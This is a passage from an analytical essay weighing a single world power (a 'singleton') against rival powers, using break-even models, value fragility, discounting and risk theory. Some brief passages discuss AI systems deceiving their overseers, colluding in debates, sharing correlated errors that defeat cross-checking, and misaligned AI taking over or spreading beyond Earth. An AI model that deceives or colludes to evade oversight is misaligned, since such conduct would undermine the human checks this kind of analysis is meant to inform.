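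The example can also support the case for a singleton. The components are safe from one another because a single kernel enforces the boundaries, and none of them can overrule it. The kernel resembles Bostrom's discreet singleton, which its inhabitants hardly notice. A defender of pluralism could reply that the kernel is safe because it is tiny and can be proved correct, and that neither has ever been true of a government. That seems right for now, and it suggests that the case against a very limited singleton is weaker than the case against an ambitious one.

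Duettmann prefers cooperation without a central enforcer. Personal AI assistants could find partners, negotiate terms and check that everyone keeps to them, which would make agreements among thousands of people much easier. She also cites work by the researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code. A program that can verify how another will respond may cooperate where it would otherwise have to guess. This might solve some of the coordination problems that Bostrom says a singleton could solve, at least among firms and citizens. Armies, whose mistakes would matter most, seem less likely to publish the code of their weapons.

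Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues defend variety on different grounds. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a "polychrome quilt", they reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and propose that AI systems follow the norms of the community they serve, that communities can change those norms, and that many overlapping bodies share in governing the systems. If they are right, aligning a singleton with "human values" would mean choosing one community's values for everybody. But their proposal offers less help when one community wants to take over the others or builds something that could kill them all.

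In the break-even model, the break-even p depends heavily on which mistakes rivals learn to correct. If correcting each other makes every year among rivals twice as good as a year under a good singleton, the break-even p only doubles, from 9 to 18 per cent, unless the improvement keeps compounding. If rivals instead learn to avoid ruin, it can rise to 87 per cent, as in the earlier example of a hazard that halves every century. Popper and Hayek mostly describe the correction of ordinary mistakes, such as bad policies and wasted resources, but the case against a singleton depends far more on whether rivals can learn to prevent unrecoverable ones.

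### Rivals with the same blind spots

Rivals can correct an error only if at least one of them does not share it. Duettmann thinks a single organisation would put less effort into searching its AI systems for flaws than a community of rivals would, and would be easier for a deceptive system to fool. She notes that the public often finds problems in released AI models that extensive internal testing missed. A commenter on her post adds that humans too weak to control a superintelligence might still decide a conflict between two superintelligences by taking sides. The commenter also thinks people could trust a debate between AI systems more if the systems had unrelated designs, because they would be less likely to collude.

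Unrelated designs may be hard to find, because developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different architectures. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging whether an experiment is safe, and the study did not directly test whether the models would share harmful goals. It does show that coming from different companies is poor evidence that two models will judge differently.

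Suppose that each AI system misses a tenth of dangerous flaws. If the systems fail independently, two together miss one flaw in a hundred, and three miss one in a thousand. But if half of the flaws each one misses are invisible to all systems trained in the same way, adding more of them cannot bring the share missed below one in twenty. People might be in more danger than before if they relaxed their own checks because ten systems had agreed.

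Shared errors weaken the case for rival powers but do not establish a case for a singleton. A singleton that relied on one AI system would have no other system to catch that system's errors. It could deliberately build several systems with different methods and data, and might make them more varied than those of rival companies that copy whatever sells. It would still have to heed a report from one of them that the singleton itself was a mistake. Rival powers can also ignore one another, but none of them can stop the others from acting on what they have found.

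## How much a permanent but imperfect order would lose

If nobody can correct a singleton, its mistakes last as long as it does, so it matters how much of the future's value they destroy. In the break-even model, every singleton was either good or bad, but a real one would more likely get some things right and others wrong.

In the model, a permanent order can be very imperfect and still be the better choice. On the usual figures, a multipolar world is worth 909 good years, while a perfectly secure singleton that was certain to be only a tenth as good per year would be worth 1,000. Someone who still prefers the multipolar world has to believe either that the hazard is much lower or, as several writers do, that ordinary-looking mistakes can destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value.

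### One missing value

Value fragility is the claim that a future whose guiding values are slightly wrong may lose most of its worth. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but does not get bored. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Another might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of what the future could be worth.

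He thinks more than one of these losses would be fatal, though not every one. He doesn't expect a clever mind to notice the gap and fill it. Human boredom, he argues, is a product of our evolution, and most goal-seeking minds would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. He also denies wanting the future to resemble the present. He thinks a good future would probably be very strange, but that it will come about only if someone who values it works for it.

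All his examples involve a mind that can remake everything and never stops pursuing its goal. A world government of human officials who undervalued art would make the world duller, but people would still paint. So value fragility is most worrying when the ruler is a misaligned AI or a regime that can design its own subjects. Nobody has worked out how hard a ruler must pursue slightly wrong values before the result becomes worthless.

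MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about much more ordinary societies. In "No Easy Eutopia", he and Fin Moorhouse list choices that could ruin a rich and peaceful future without its inhabitants noticing. The table gives some of them. Each would be a grave loss according to at least one serious moral view, so a permanent order often has no safe option.

| Question | Mistake in one direction | Mistake in the other |
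|---|---|---|
| What rights should digital minds have? | Owners treat conscious machines like any other software | Fast-multiplying machines outvote humans, and what is distinctive about human values disappears |
| How many people should there be? | A small, happy population forgoes nearly all the good lives it could have supported | Vast numbers of short or mediocre lives make the world worse |
| What makes a life good? | Machines feel endless bliss without knowledge, friends or freedom | Rich, striving lives use up resources that could have produced far more happiness |
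| Who should own space? | A handful of early settlers take almost everything | Equal shares go partly to people who waste them or use them for harm |

History gives the argument some support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. A singleton founded in 1700 would very likely have made slavery permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people today also live in a moral catastrophe, and mention the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms every year.

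They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but a product of only 0.03. If each score is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean value of a future is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

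The result depends heavily on the five scores being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and space. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the product as a toy model, and nobody knows the real number of factors or how closely they are linked.

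### Is a decent future nearly as good as possible?

Many people would say that safety, plenty and freedom are enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world. On the view they call easy eutopia, futures like this are close to the best possible. If that view is right, a permanent order would lose little as long as it was safe and decent.

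They measure value by gambles. If a 50 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 50 per cent chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, then the best feasible future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia. If eutopia is as hard to reach as they think, people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of it and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. Few people would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better than common-sense utopia. These intuitions are consistent with almost any answer, since common-sense utopia could still be worth 1 per cent of the best future or 60 per cent.

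Much of the disagreement is about whether value keeps growing in proportion to the number of good lives. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good, a paradise that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible. On that view, a world government that forbade settlement beyond the Solar System would lose almost all possible value, however happy its citizens were. Someone who thinks that value has a ceiling, and that a few billion good lives come near it, would see little loss in the restriction. Most people's intuitions are closer to this second view, but MacAskill and Moorhouse find it surprisingly difficult to turn those intuitions into a consistent theory.

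MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects the future after that to be worth less than 10 per cent of the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10, removing all the risk would gain 2 per cent of the value of the best future, while perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would gain 72 per cent. This seems to weaken the case for a singleton whose main merit is safety. But the 80 per cent covers only one century, and safety would be much more valuable if the risk recurred in later centuries.

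### Dichotomy

Bostrom's rule of thumb for benefiting the world impartially is "Maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, one without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, and nothing people do can put the future anywhere else. If this is true, a singleton good enough to avoid the worthless cluster is nearly as good as any other, and only its safety matters.

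MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons for believing this, one of which is convergence. Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all drift towards the best path. Growing wealth might help, because people would soon have all they want for themselves and could spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to be the richest person alive. Spending on ideals doesn't guarantee a good result either, since people might fill the galaxies with temples to their favourite god. An immortal dictator whom nobody can challenge need not converge on the best path, so convergence seems more plausible in an open society, where people keep hearing arguments they dislike.

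Another reason is the ceiling on value, which would let most surviving civilisations come close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the ceiling could be at the right height, since it must be low enough for most futures to get near it but high enough that the present world is still far from it. If there are many alien civilisations, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would also have little effect in practice, because humanity's contribution would be tiny, and over such a small range even a curve that levels off is almost a straight line.

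The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other, so a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi warn against inferring this from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Very few arrangements are cars, yet General Motors makes cars. The argument depends instead on how people are likely to use resources, and the evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and most people in informal polls refused a 50 per cent risk of death for an indefinitely long life of bliss. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best use is so much better than the rest.

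MacAskill and Assadi have two more general objections. First, different groups may divide up the future, so part of it could be excellent and part of it worthless. Second, someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should expect a spread of outcomes, because averaging a two-humped distribution with a smooth one fills in the middle. The second objection fails if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, because the views with the highest stakes would then dominate the average. They reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a view on which the best outcome is a hundred thousand times better, then to one on which it is ten billion times better, and so on until the expected value is undefined.

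### The Strong World Government

In their main counterexample to Maxipok, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered weapons. A singleton, in the form of a strong world government, would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Maxipok recommends creating the government, but the expected value of the future is 0.95 with it and 0.99 without it, so Maxipok gives the wrong answer.

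MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid one, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for the action:

Overall impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from safety, here 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The second is the change in the quality of the surviving future, here 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is −0.04.

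But the example counts only one century of risk. If terrorists could still build such weapons in later centuries, the world without a government would face the 1 per cent risk in each of them. The table shows the chance of surviving the whole dangerous period, assuming that nearly all the future's value comes afterwards.

| How long the risk lasts | Chance of surviving without the government | Largest permanent loss at which the government is still the better choice |
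|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 99% | 1% |
| 5 centuries | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| 6 centuries | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 20 centuries | 82% | 18% |
| 100 centuries | 37% | 63% |

The government becomes the better choice after a little over five centuries. If the future were short, it would take longer to become the better choice, because people would bear the 5 per cent loss from the start while the danger was still building up. In a future of ten centuries, with the risk present throughout, the two options are almost equal in value. In the break-even model, where the risk never ends and the discount rate is 0.01 per cent a year, the government is worth about 9,500 good years and the world without it about 5,000.

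The figure of 5 per cent is just as uncertain as the duration. If the future's value is a product of factors that include freedom and diversity, an authoritarian regime that halved one of them would destroy half of that value, and the danger would have to last about 69 centuries to justify accepting the regime. If it halved both, three quarters would be lost, and the danger would have to last about 138 centuries. Someone who thinks value is fragile should accept such a government only if the danger would last a very long time, while someone who thinks a decent future is nearly perfect might accept it if the danger would last a few centuries.

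The case against the government also depends on the loss lasting. If the government fell or reformed itself, and its effects faded, it would damage only part of the future. With one century of risk, the government would be the better choice if the 5 per cent loss affected less than a fifth of the future's value. Some people doubt that anything except extinction has effects that last millions of years, and on their view the government is clearly the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi disagree, and think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century.

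Defenders of Maxipok can reasonably reply to the whole example that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, and that one case in which it fails does not show that another rule would do better. They can also replace Dichotomy with the weaker claim that most permanent mistakes that take humanity off the best path lose over 90 per cent of its value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction. A mistake of that size would qualify, so people following Maxipok would already try to avoid it. A permanent loss of exactly 5 per cent would be an unusual case. The weaker claim seems right if value is very fragile, though it leaves out divided futures.

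MacAskill and Assadi propose working on any "grand challenge", meaning a decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This goal covers more of what matters but gives less guidance. It may also be harder to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world more easily than they could agree on which institutions to make permanent.

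### Competition can lose values too

An obvious argument against trusting one ruler is that the outcome is fragile. If a founder has to answer five independent moral questions correctly and has an 80 per cent chance on each, the chance of getting all five right is 33 per cent. With ten questions it is 11 per cent. Both figures are well below the 55 per cent that the break-even model requires if each year under a bad singleton cancels out a good year.

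Rivals can lose values without anyone deciding to give them up, as Bostrom feared would happen among minds that copy themselves. If value is fragile, competition could do nearly as much damage by removing only consciousness or sympathy as by removing everything people care about. Yudkowsky adds that such a loss would be permanent, since nobody would be left who wanted the missing value back.

Suppose that a multipolar world faces no risk of catastrophe, but competition erodes each of five factors by 1 per cent a century. If the value of the future is the average of the factors, that world is worth 5,000 good years, half as much as a perfect and permanent singleton. If it is their product, that world is worth about 1,670. A singleton whose founder has an 80 per cent chance of getting each factor right is worth 8,000 good years by the average and about 3,280 by the product. On these invented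 numbers, fragility reduces the value of both worlds by a similar proportion and hardly changes the comparison. The important question is whether a founder's mistakes would lose more value than competition would, and fragility alone doesn't answer it.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that evolution would make all societies alike, because future people will understand the process and can coordinate to prevent it. Such coordination is easier for a single power than for rivals. Competition also produced human curiosity and affection, so it need not destroy them. But it did so among animals that had to raise children and live in groups, and minds that copy themselves would need to do neither.

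### Divided futures and trade

When several groups each control part of the future, one group's mistake doesn't ruin the rest. Suppose ten groups each hold a tenth of all resources and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of using them well. On average, a tenth of the future goes well, the same as if one ruler with a 10 per cent chance held everything. But the single ruler produces a perfect future one time in ten and a worthless one otherwise. With ten groups, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but only about a 1 in 600 chance that half or more do.

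If value grows in proportion to resources, a single order and a divided future are equally good. If value has a ceiling and one successful group is enough to come near it, dividing the future is far better. Division doesn't help if every group goes wrong in its own way, because the combined result is still worthless.

Division also means that giving people with better values slightly more influence when settlement begins could slightly improve the whole long-term future, as MacAskill and Assadi point out. This holds best when there are few groups. With thousands of them, the total would be close to the average, and no single group would matter much. Surviving until the division would then matter most, which is roughly what Maxipok recommends.

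Trade could raise the average. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the world might reach a near-best future even if only some people have the right values, as long as they can bargain with the others. The next essay in the series, "Convergence and Compromise", discusses this possibility.

Suppose two groups each own half of the reachable galaxies. One wants as many flourishing lives as possible and doesn't care where they are. The other wants to keep the nearest tenth of space as a nature reserve and has little use for the rest. If the first group helps to protect the reserve in exchange for the remaining space, both get more of what they want. If flourishing lives are what matter, the share of the future that goes well rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Groups with directly opposed aims have less to trade. But even they might agree on ways of living that both consider 80 per cent as good as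 their ideal, and each would prefer those throughout space to its own ideal in only half of it.

A single ruler with the wrong values would have no reason to make such bargains, because it would already own everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to think that people with better values would be more likely to win by force, so they expect a poor result without compromise. Trade among rivals depends on agreements that hold and on conquest costing more than buying. A singleton could allow the same exchanges if it gave its member groups secure property.

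### Worse than extinction

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future, which they call common-sense infernotopia, in which someone has used the whole Solar System to keep enormous numbers of beings in excruciating pain throughout long lives. Such a future seems roughly ten times worse with ten times as many victims, whereas a wonderful society may not become ten times better by growing ten times larger. They conclude that there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, even if goodness is limited.

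Under that combination, even a minuscule chance of a universe devoted to suffering would make humanity's survival bad on average. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so if one happy star system is already close to the ceiling, such a universe would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. MacAskill and Assadi count this against combining a low ceiling with the goal of survival.

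Less extreme weights on suffering still matter. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Suppose that a singleton has a 50 per cent chance of being good and a small chance of being so cruel that each year cancels ten good ones, and is otherwise worthless. On the usual figures for h and d, it beats a multipolar world only if the chance of cruelty is below about 4 per cent. If a cruel year cancelled a thousand good ones, the limit would be about 1 in 2,400.

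Beings in unbearable pain would presumably end their lives if they could, so a hell could last only if someone stopped them. A sadistic dictator might do so, and so might a rival power that used suffering as a weapon. A power that did not mind suffering could threaten to create millions of tormented minds unless a more compassionate rival gave up territory. Yielding would invite more threats, but refusing might lead the threatener to carry this one out to make its next threat credible. Compassionate powers would be the most vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, and the verification technology that lets rivals trust each other's promises would also make their threats more believable.

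A very small amount of suffering might spoil a divided future. If rivals used 1 per cent of their resources to carry out threats, and a unit of suffering outweighed a hundred units of happiness, the multipolar world would be worth about nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if value has an upper limit but good and bad things are counted separately, devoting one part in 10²² of resources to suffering is enough to prevent a mostly great future. The same would be true of a singleton that tolerated cruelty in a single star system.

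A singleton could forbid such threats, since it would have no rivals. In the break-even model, this advantage matters little when the multipolar world is already dangerous. If threats made that world worthless, the break-even p would fall only from 55 to 50 per cent if each year under a bad singleton cancels one good year, and from 92 to 91 per cent if it cancels ten. In a much safer multipolar world, with a hazard of 0.001 per cent a year, it would fall from about 95 to 50 per cent in the milder case. Threats therefore matter most among rivals who are unlikely to destroy one another, such as the owners of star systems that nobody can conquer.

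## Discounting and the length of the future

A permanent flaw in a singleton and a small yearly danger among rivals both do most of their harm in the distant future, so their importance depends on how much weight that future gets. The discount rate d sets this weight in the break-even model, and the calculations so far have mostly used 0.01 per cent a year. Economists who advise governments on long-lived projects often recommend rates more than a hundred times as high, and at those rates the gamble on a singleton is rarely worth taking.

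### Impatience, wealth and the end of the world

One reason for counting a future benefit less is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. Another is growing wealth, because an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and later generations will probably be richer. A third is the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy the benefit. The usual way to combine these reasons is a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published on the subject in 1928:

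r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra unit of consumption loses value the later it comes, δ is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less the later it comes, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Delay multiplies the value of an extra unit at time t by e^(−δt), and growth multiplies it by a factor that shrinks at the rate ηg, so r = δ + ηg.

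People who accept the formula still disagree about the result because they put different numbers into it. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* lists discount rates of 5 per cent for the economist William Nordhaus and 6 per cent for Martin Weitzman. According to *A formula for success* (2020), a paper by the consultancy Oxera, the British government discounted the first thirty years of a project at 3.5 per cent and later years at lower rates.

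The *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a discount rate of only 1.4 per cent, with g at 1.3, η at 1 and δ at 0.1. Stern agreed with Ramsey, who had called it "ethically indefensible" to care less about later generations out of impatience. His δ reflects only the chance that a disaster such as a meteorite strike will prevent those generations from existing. A δ of 0.1 per cent a year implies an almost 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century, while 1.5 per cent would imply a 78 per cent chance. Stern thought even the 10 per cent figure seemed high, since humanity could hardly have lasted so long under such a risk.

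### Which rate belongs in the model

The break-even model adds up the value of whole years of life, not extra pounds, so d should leave out the ηg term, which accounts for growing wealth. A government's 3.5 per cent discount rate is therefore the wrong number to use, because that term normally makes up more than half of it. Stern also warned that discount rates are valid only for small changes to a given future. That warning applies here because a world under one power and a world of rivals are very different futures.

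Even Stern's 0.1 per cent may be too high. He meant it to cover disasters unconnected with the choice under study, and gave nuclear war as a possible example. Nuclear war is mostly separate from climate policy, but it is one of the main issues in choosing between a singleton and rivals, and the hazard rate h already includes it. Only dangers that threaten both worlds equally belong in d. Anyone who sets both h and d at 0.1 per cent to account for nuclear war counts it twice.

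The table shows what happens as d rises. It assumes that h is 0.1 per cent a year, that a singleton is perfectly secure, and that a good singleton is no better per year than a multipolar world.

| Discount rate d | Worth of a multipolar world, in good years | Worth of a good singleton | Break-even p if a bad singleton is worthless | Break-even p if each bad year cancels a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
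| 0.01% | 909 | 10,000 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 75% |
| 1% | 91 | 100 | 91% | 95% |
| 3% | 32 | 33 | 97% | 98% |

A high discount rate makes a permanent tyranny seem less bad. At 3 per cent, the first century holds 95 per cent of total discounted value, whereas at 0.01 per cent it holds only 1 per cent. At the higher rate, a tyranny lasting one century is therefore almost as bad as an eternal one. One might expect impatient people to worry less about a bad singleton and accept the gamble more readily.

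A higher discount rate makes the gamble on a singleton less attractive because it shrinks the gain from a good singleton much more than the loss from a bad one. A world of rivals starts out as good as a world under a good singleton, and the rivals have only a one in a thousand chance of destroying themselves in the first year, so a good singleton's advantage builds up slowly over centuries. A bad singleton does its damage from the first day. When d rises from 0.01 to 3 per cent, the loss from ending up with a worthless singleton falls from 909 good years to 32, while the gain from a good one falls from about 9,100 good years to one.

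### Is impatience defensible?

The argument against impatience is that when someone suffers should not affect how bad the suffering is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the suffering of eight billion people in 500 years would count for less than that of 2,500 people today. Greaves describes another objection. If Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, her life would be slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, then living later would be better for her and worse for nobody. But someone who discounts welfare may have to call it the worse outcome.

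In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) object that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, the view that people may give extra weight to those close to them. On this view, a generation may favour itself, just as parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that complete impartiality asks too much. He calculated that, under some plausible assumptions, it would require people to save over two thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer anyway.

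These are good reasons to let people keep some of their money, but weaker reasons to impose a permanent order. A father may spend more on his daughter than on a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle him to bind the stranger's descendants forever. The democratic argument that governments should discount the future because their citizens do has the same weakness, since the people who would live longest under a singleton have no vote on whether to found it.

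Dropping discounting altogether also causes problems. If d is zero and the singleton is perfectly secure, a good singleton has infinite value, so any chance of getting one, however small, justifies the gamble unless a bad one is worse than nothing. Greaves reports that many economists take such infinities as a reason for a positive rate. Partha Dasgupta replies that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough. But a rate that small would leave the break-even p close to zero. The better remedy is to doubt that any singleton is perfectly secure. If the singleton's own hazard is k and the rivals' is h, the break-even p without discounting is k/h.

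### Not knowing the right rate

Many people will be unsure whether impatience is justified, and how they handle this doubt can decide which danger they judge worse. Weitzman argued that they should average the weights that different discount rates give to a future year, rather than the rates themselves. Over long periods, the average weight then falls at close to the lowest rate, because the higher rates have already reduced their weights to almost nothing.

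Suppose someone thinks that discount rates of 0.01 per cent and 3 per cent are equally likely to be right. Averaging the worth of each future under the two rates gives a break-even p of 9 per cent, the same as if the low rate were certain. Using the average rate, about 1.5 per cent, would instead give 94 per cent. When worth is averaged, even a 1 per cent chance that the low rate is right lowers the threshold from 97 per cent, its value if the high rate were certain, to 31 per cent.

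This gives one view great influence over the decision only because more is at stake if it is true. The result also depends on the unit of comparison. Christian Gollier showed that if people compare values at a future date instead of today, Weitzman's argument reverses and the highest rate dominates. If each view counted the whole future under a good singleton as one unit, the break-even p would be 53 per cent. No method is generally accepted, so a person torn between the two rates has no firm threshold.

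### When discounting favours the singleton

A singleton might bring large benefits immediately, for example by ending wars and military spending. If a good singleton were 50 per cent better per year than a multipolar world, the break-even p would still rise with the discount rate, but only from 6 to 65 per cent over the range in the table.

Discounting can make the singleton the better choice if its dangers come later than its benefits. Suppose that a singleton is certain to start well, is 50 per cent better per year than the multipolar world, and has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently worthless. At a discount rate of 0.01 per cent, the singleton is worth 714 good years and the multipolar world 909. The two are equal at 0.1 per cent, and at 1 per cent the singleton is ahead by 125 to 91. If the corrupted singleton were instead so bad that each year under it cancelled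 a good one, the singleton would be worth about minus 8,800 good years at 0.01 per cent, but it would still be ahead by 108 to 91 at 1 per cent. A founder with a high discount rate could therefore knowingly choose a regime that would probably become a disaster.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a similar reversal in the decision of when to launch a superintelligent machine. If life afterwards is longer but no better, discounting is a reason to wait, because the risk comes now and the extra years come later. If life afterwards is much better, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want the improvement early.

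### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist. In its simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everybody is below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years. In later versions of the model, the launch can wait while the technology becomes safer, and some delay is usually justified if the initial risk is high.

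In the break-even model, a person-affecting view works like a discount rate equal to the death rate. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, the break-even p is about 96 per cent. It falls to about 42 per cent if new medicine gives them 1,400 years under either a singleton or rival powers. If only a singleton could provide the medicine, the break-even p would fall to about 3 per cent, but rival powers would also have strong reason to develop it. A person-affecting view therefore does not always favour caution about a singleton.

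A milder view gives later people some weight. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in Future Matters, argue that even someone who prefers to count only existing people should allow for being wrong, and that there could be so many future people that even a low value for each matters greatly. If later people count for 1 per cent as much as those now alive, the break-even p in the 40-year case falls from 96 to 34 per cent.

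*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) also focuses on the present, but without claiming that future people matter less. Barnett argues that nobody can predict effects over billions of years, when experts on housing policy still disagree about the next twenty. He also thinks that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so human extinction would not leave the universe empty. For him, the main question is then how many of the eight billion people now alive AI would kill and how many it would save. He would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

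Those judgements fit a simple count of lives. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI could prevent them all, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. That is an upper limit, because new drugs take years to test and distribute. In a reply to the post, Charlie Guthmann adds that Barnett cannot claim not to know the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed.

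David Denkenberger objected that the distant future can be ignored only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only delay the loss of human control, in which case the effects of preventing it would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that the stakes would be enormous even if the chance of keeping control permanently were only 1 per cent.

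Barnett's demand that people show a lasting and predictable effect applies directly to singletons, though he is not writing about them. A regime with machine enforcers is one of the best candidates for such an effect. If every singleton, good or bad, instead gave way to a multipolar world after a century on average, the break-even p would still be 9 per cent at the usual rates, because good and bad outcomes would fade alike. But a good singleton would be worth only about 90 good years more than a multipolar world, so the risk of destroying the world while founding it would matter far more. Even if the singleton were certain to be good, the attempt would be worthwhile only if that risk were below about 9 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for a permanent one.

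### Growth and dispersal

A civilisation that spread through space might support more lives every century, and if twice as many good lives are twice as good, this growth offsets discounting. The growth cannot stay exponential, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Under cubic growth, the annual growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.03 per cent after ten thousand.

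That is still enough to outweigh a discount rate of 0.01 per cent for 30,000 years. The value of a future that grows this way is proportional to 1/(d + h)⁴ instead of 1/(d + h), so the break-even p becomes (d/(d + h))⁴. With the usual figures, it falls from 9 per cent to about 1 in 15,000 if a bad singleton is merely worthless. For an impatient person with a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would fall only from 97 to 88 per cent.

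However, settling space might also make the rivals much safer. A war or an engineered disease that killed everyone on Earth might not reach people around another star, and if star systems are easy to defend, conquest would be rare. Suppose that rivals face a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for 500 years, after which their settlements are too scattered for anything to destroy them all. If nearly all value comes after that, the break-even p is again their chance of lasting that long, about 61 per cent. If they needed only a century to scatter that widely, p would be about 90 per cent. Growth then no longer favours the singleton, because rivals who survive the dangerous period have the same vast future.

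This depends on dispersal removing nearly all of the danger. If a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year still threatened every settlement at once, the break-even p in the 500-year case would fall from 61 to about 4 per cent. Misaligned AI is the most obvious threat of that kind, since it could travel to other stars at least as easily as people could.

Expansion may also be dangerous in itself. Future Matters reports that the legal scholar Chase Hamilton has described several ways careless space development might increase existential risk, and thinks the present laissez-faire approach gives no protection against them. If competition to settle space tripled the hazard to 0.3 per cent a year, the rivals' chance of lasting 500 years would fall from 61 to 22 per cent. A singleton could settle space more cautiously, but it would have a motive to prevent settlement, because distant colonies might escape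 its control. If it did, it would be safe but would give up nearly all the growth that made its safety so valuable.

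## Attitudes to risk

Two people can agree on the discount rate, the probability of every outcome and how good each would be, and still disagree about whether to found a singleton, because one is more willing to gamble. Every break-even p so far is based on risk neutrality, which means judging an option only by its expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between a guaranteed value of 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

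Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected value favours the riskier reserve by 50 to 49, but it seems quite rational for her to take the 49. She does so because she minds the chance of seeing nothing, not because each extra species pleases her less.

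### Buchak's formula

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the leading theory of such preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She calls it risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let u be the value of each and Pₖ the probability of getting xₖ or something better. The option is then worth:

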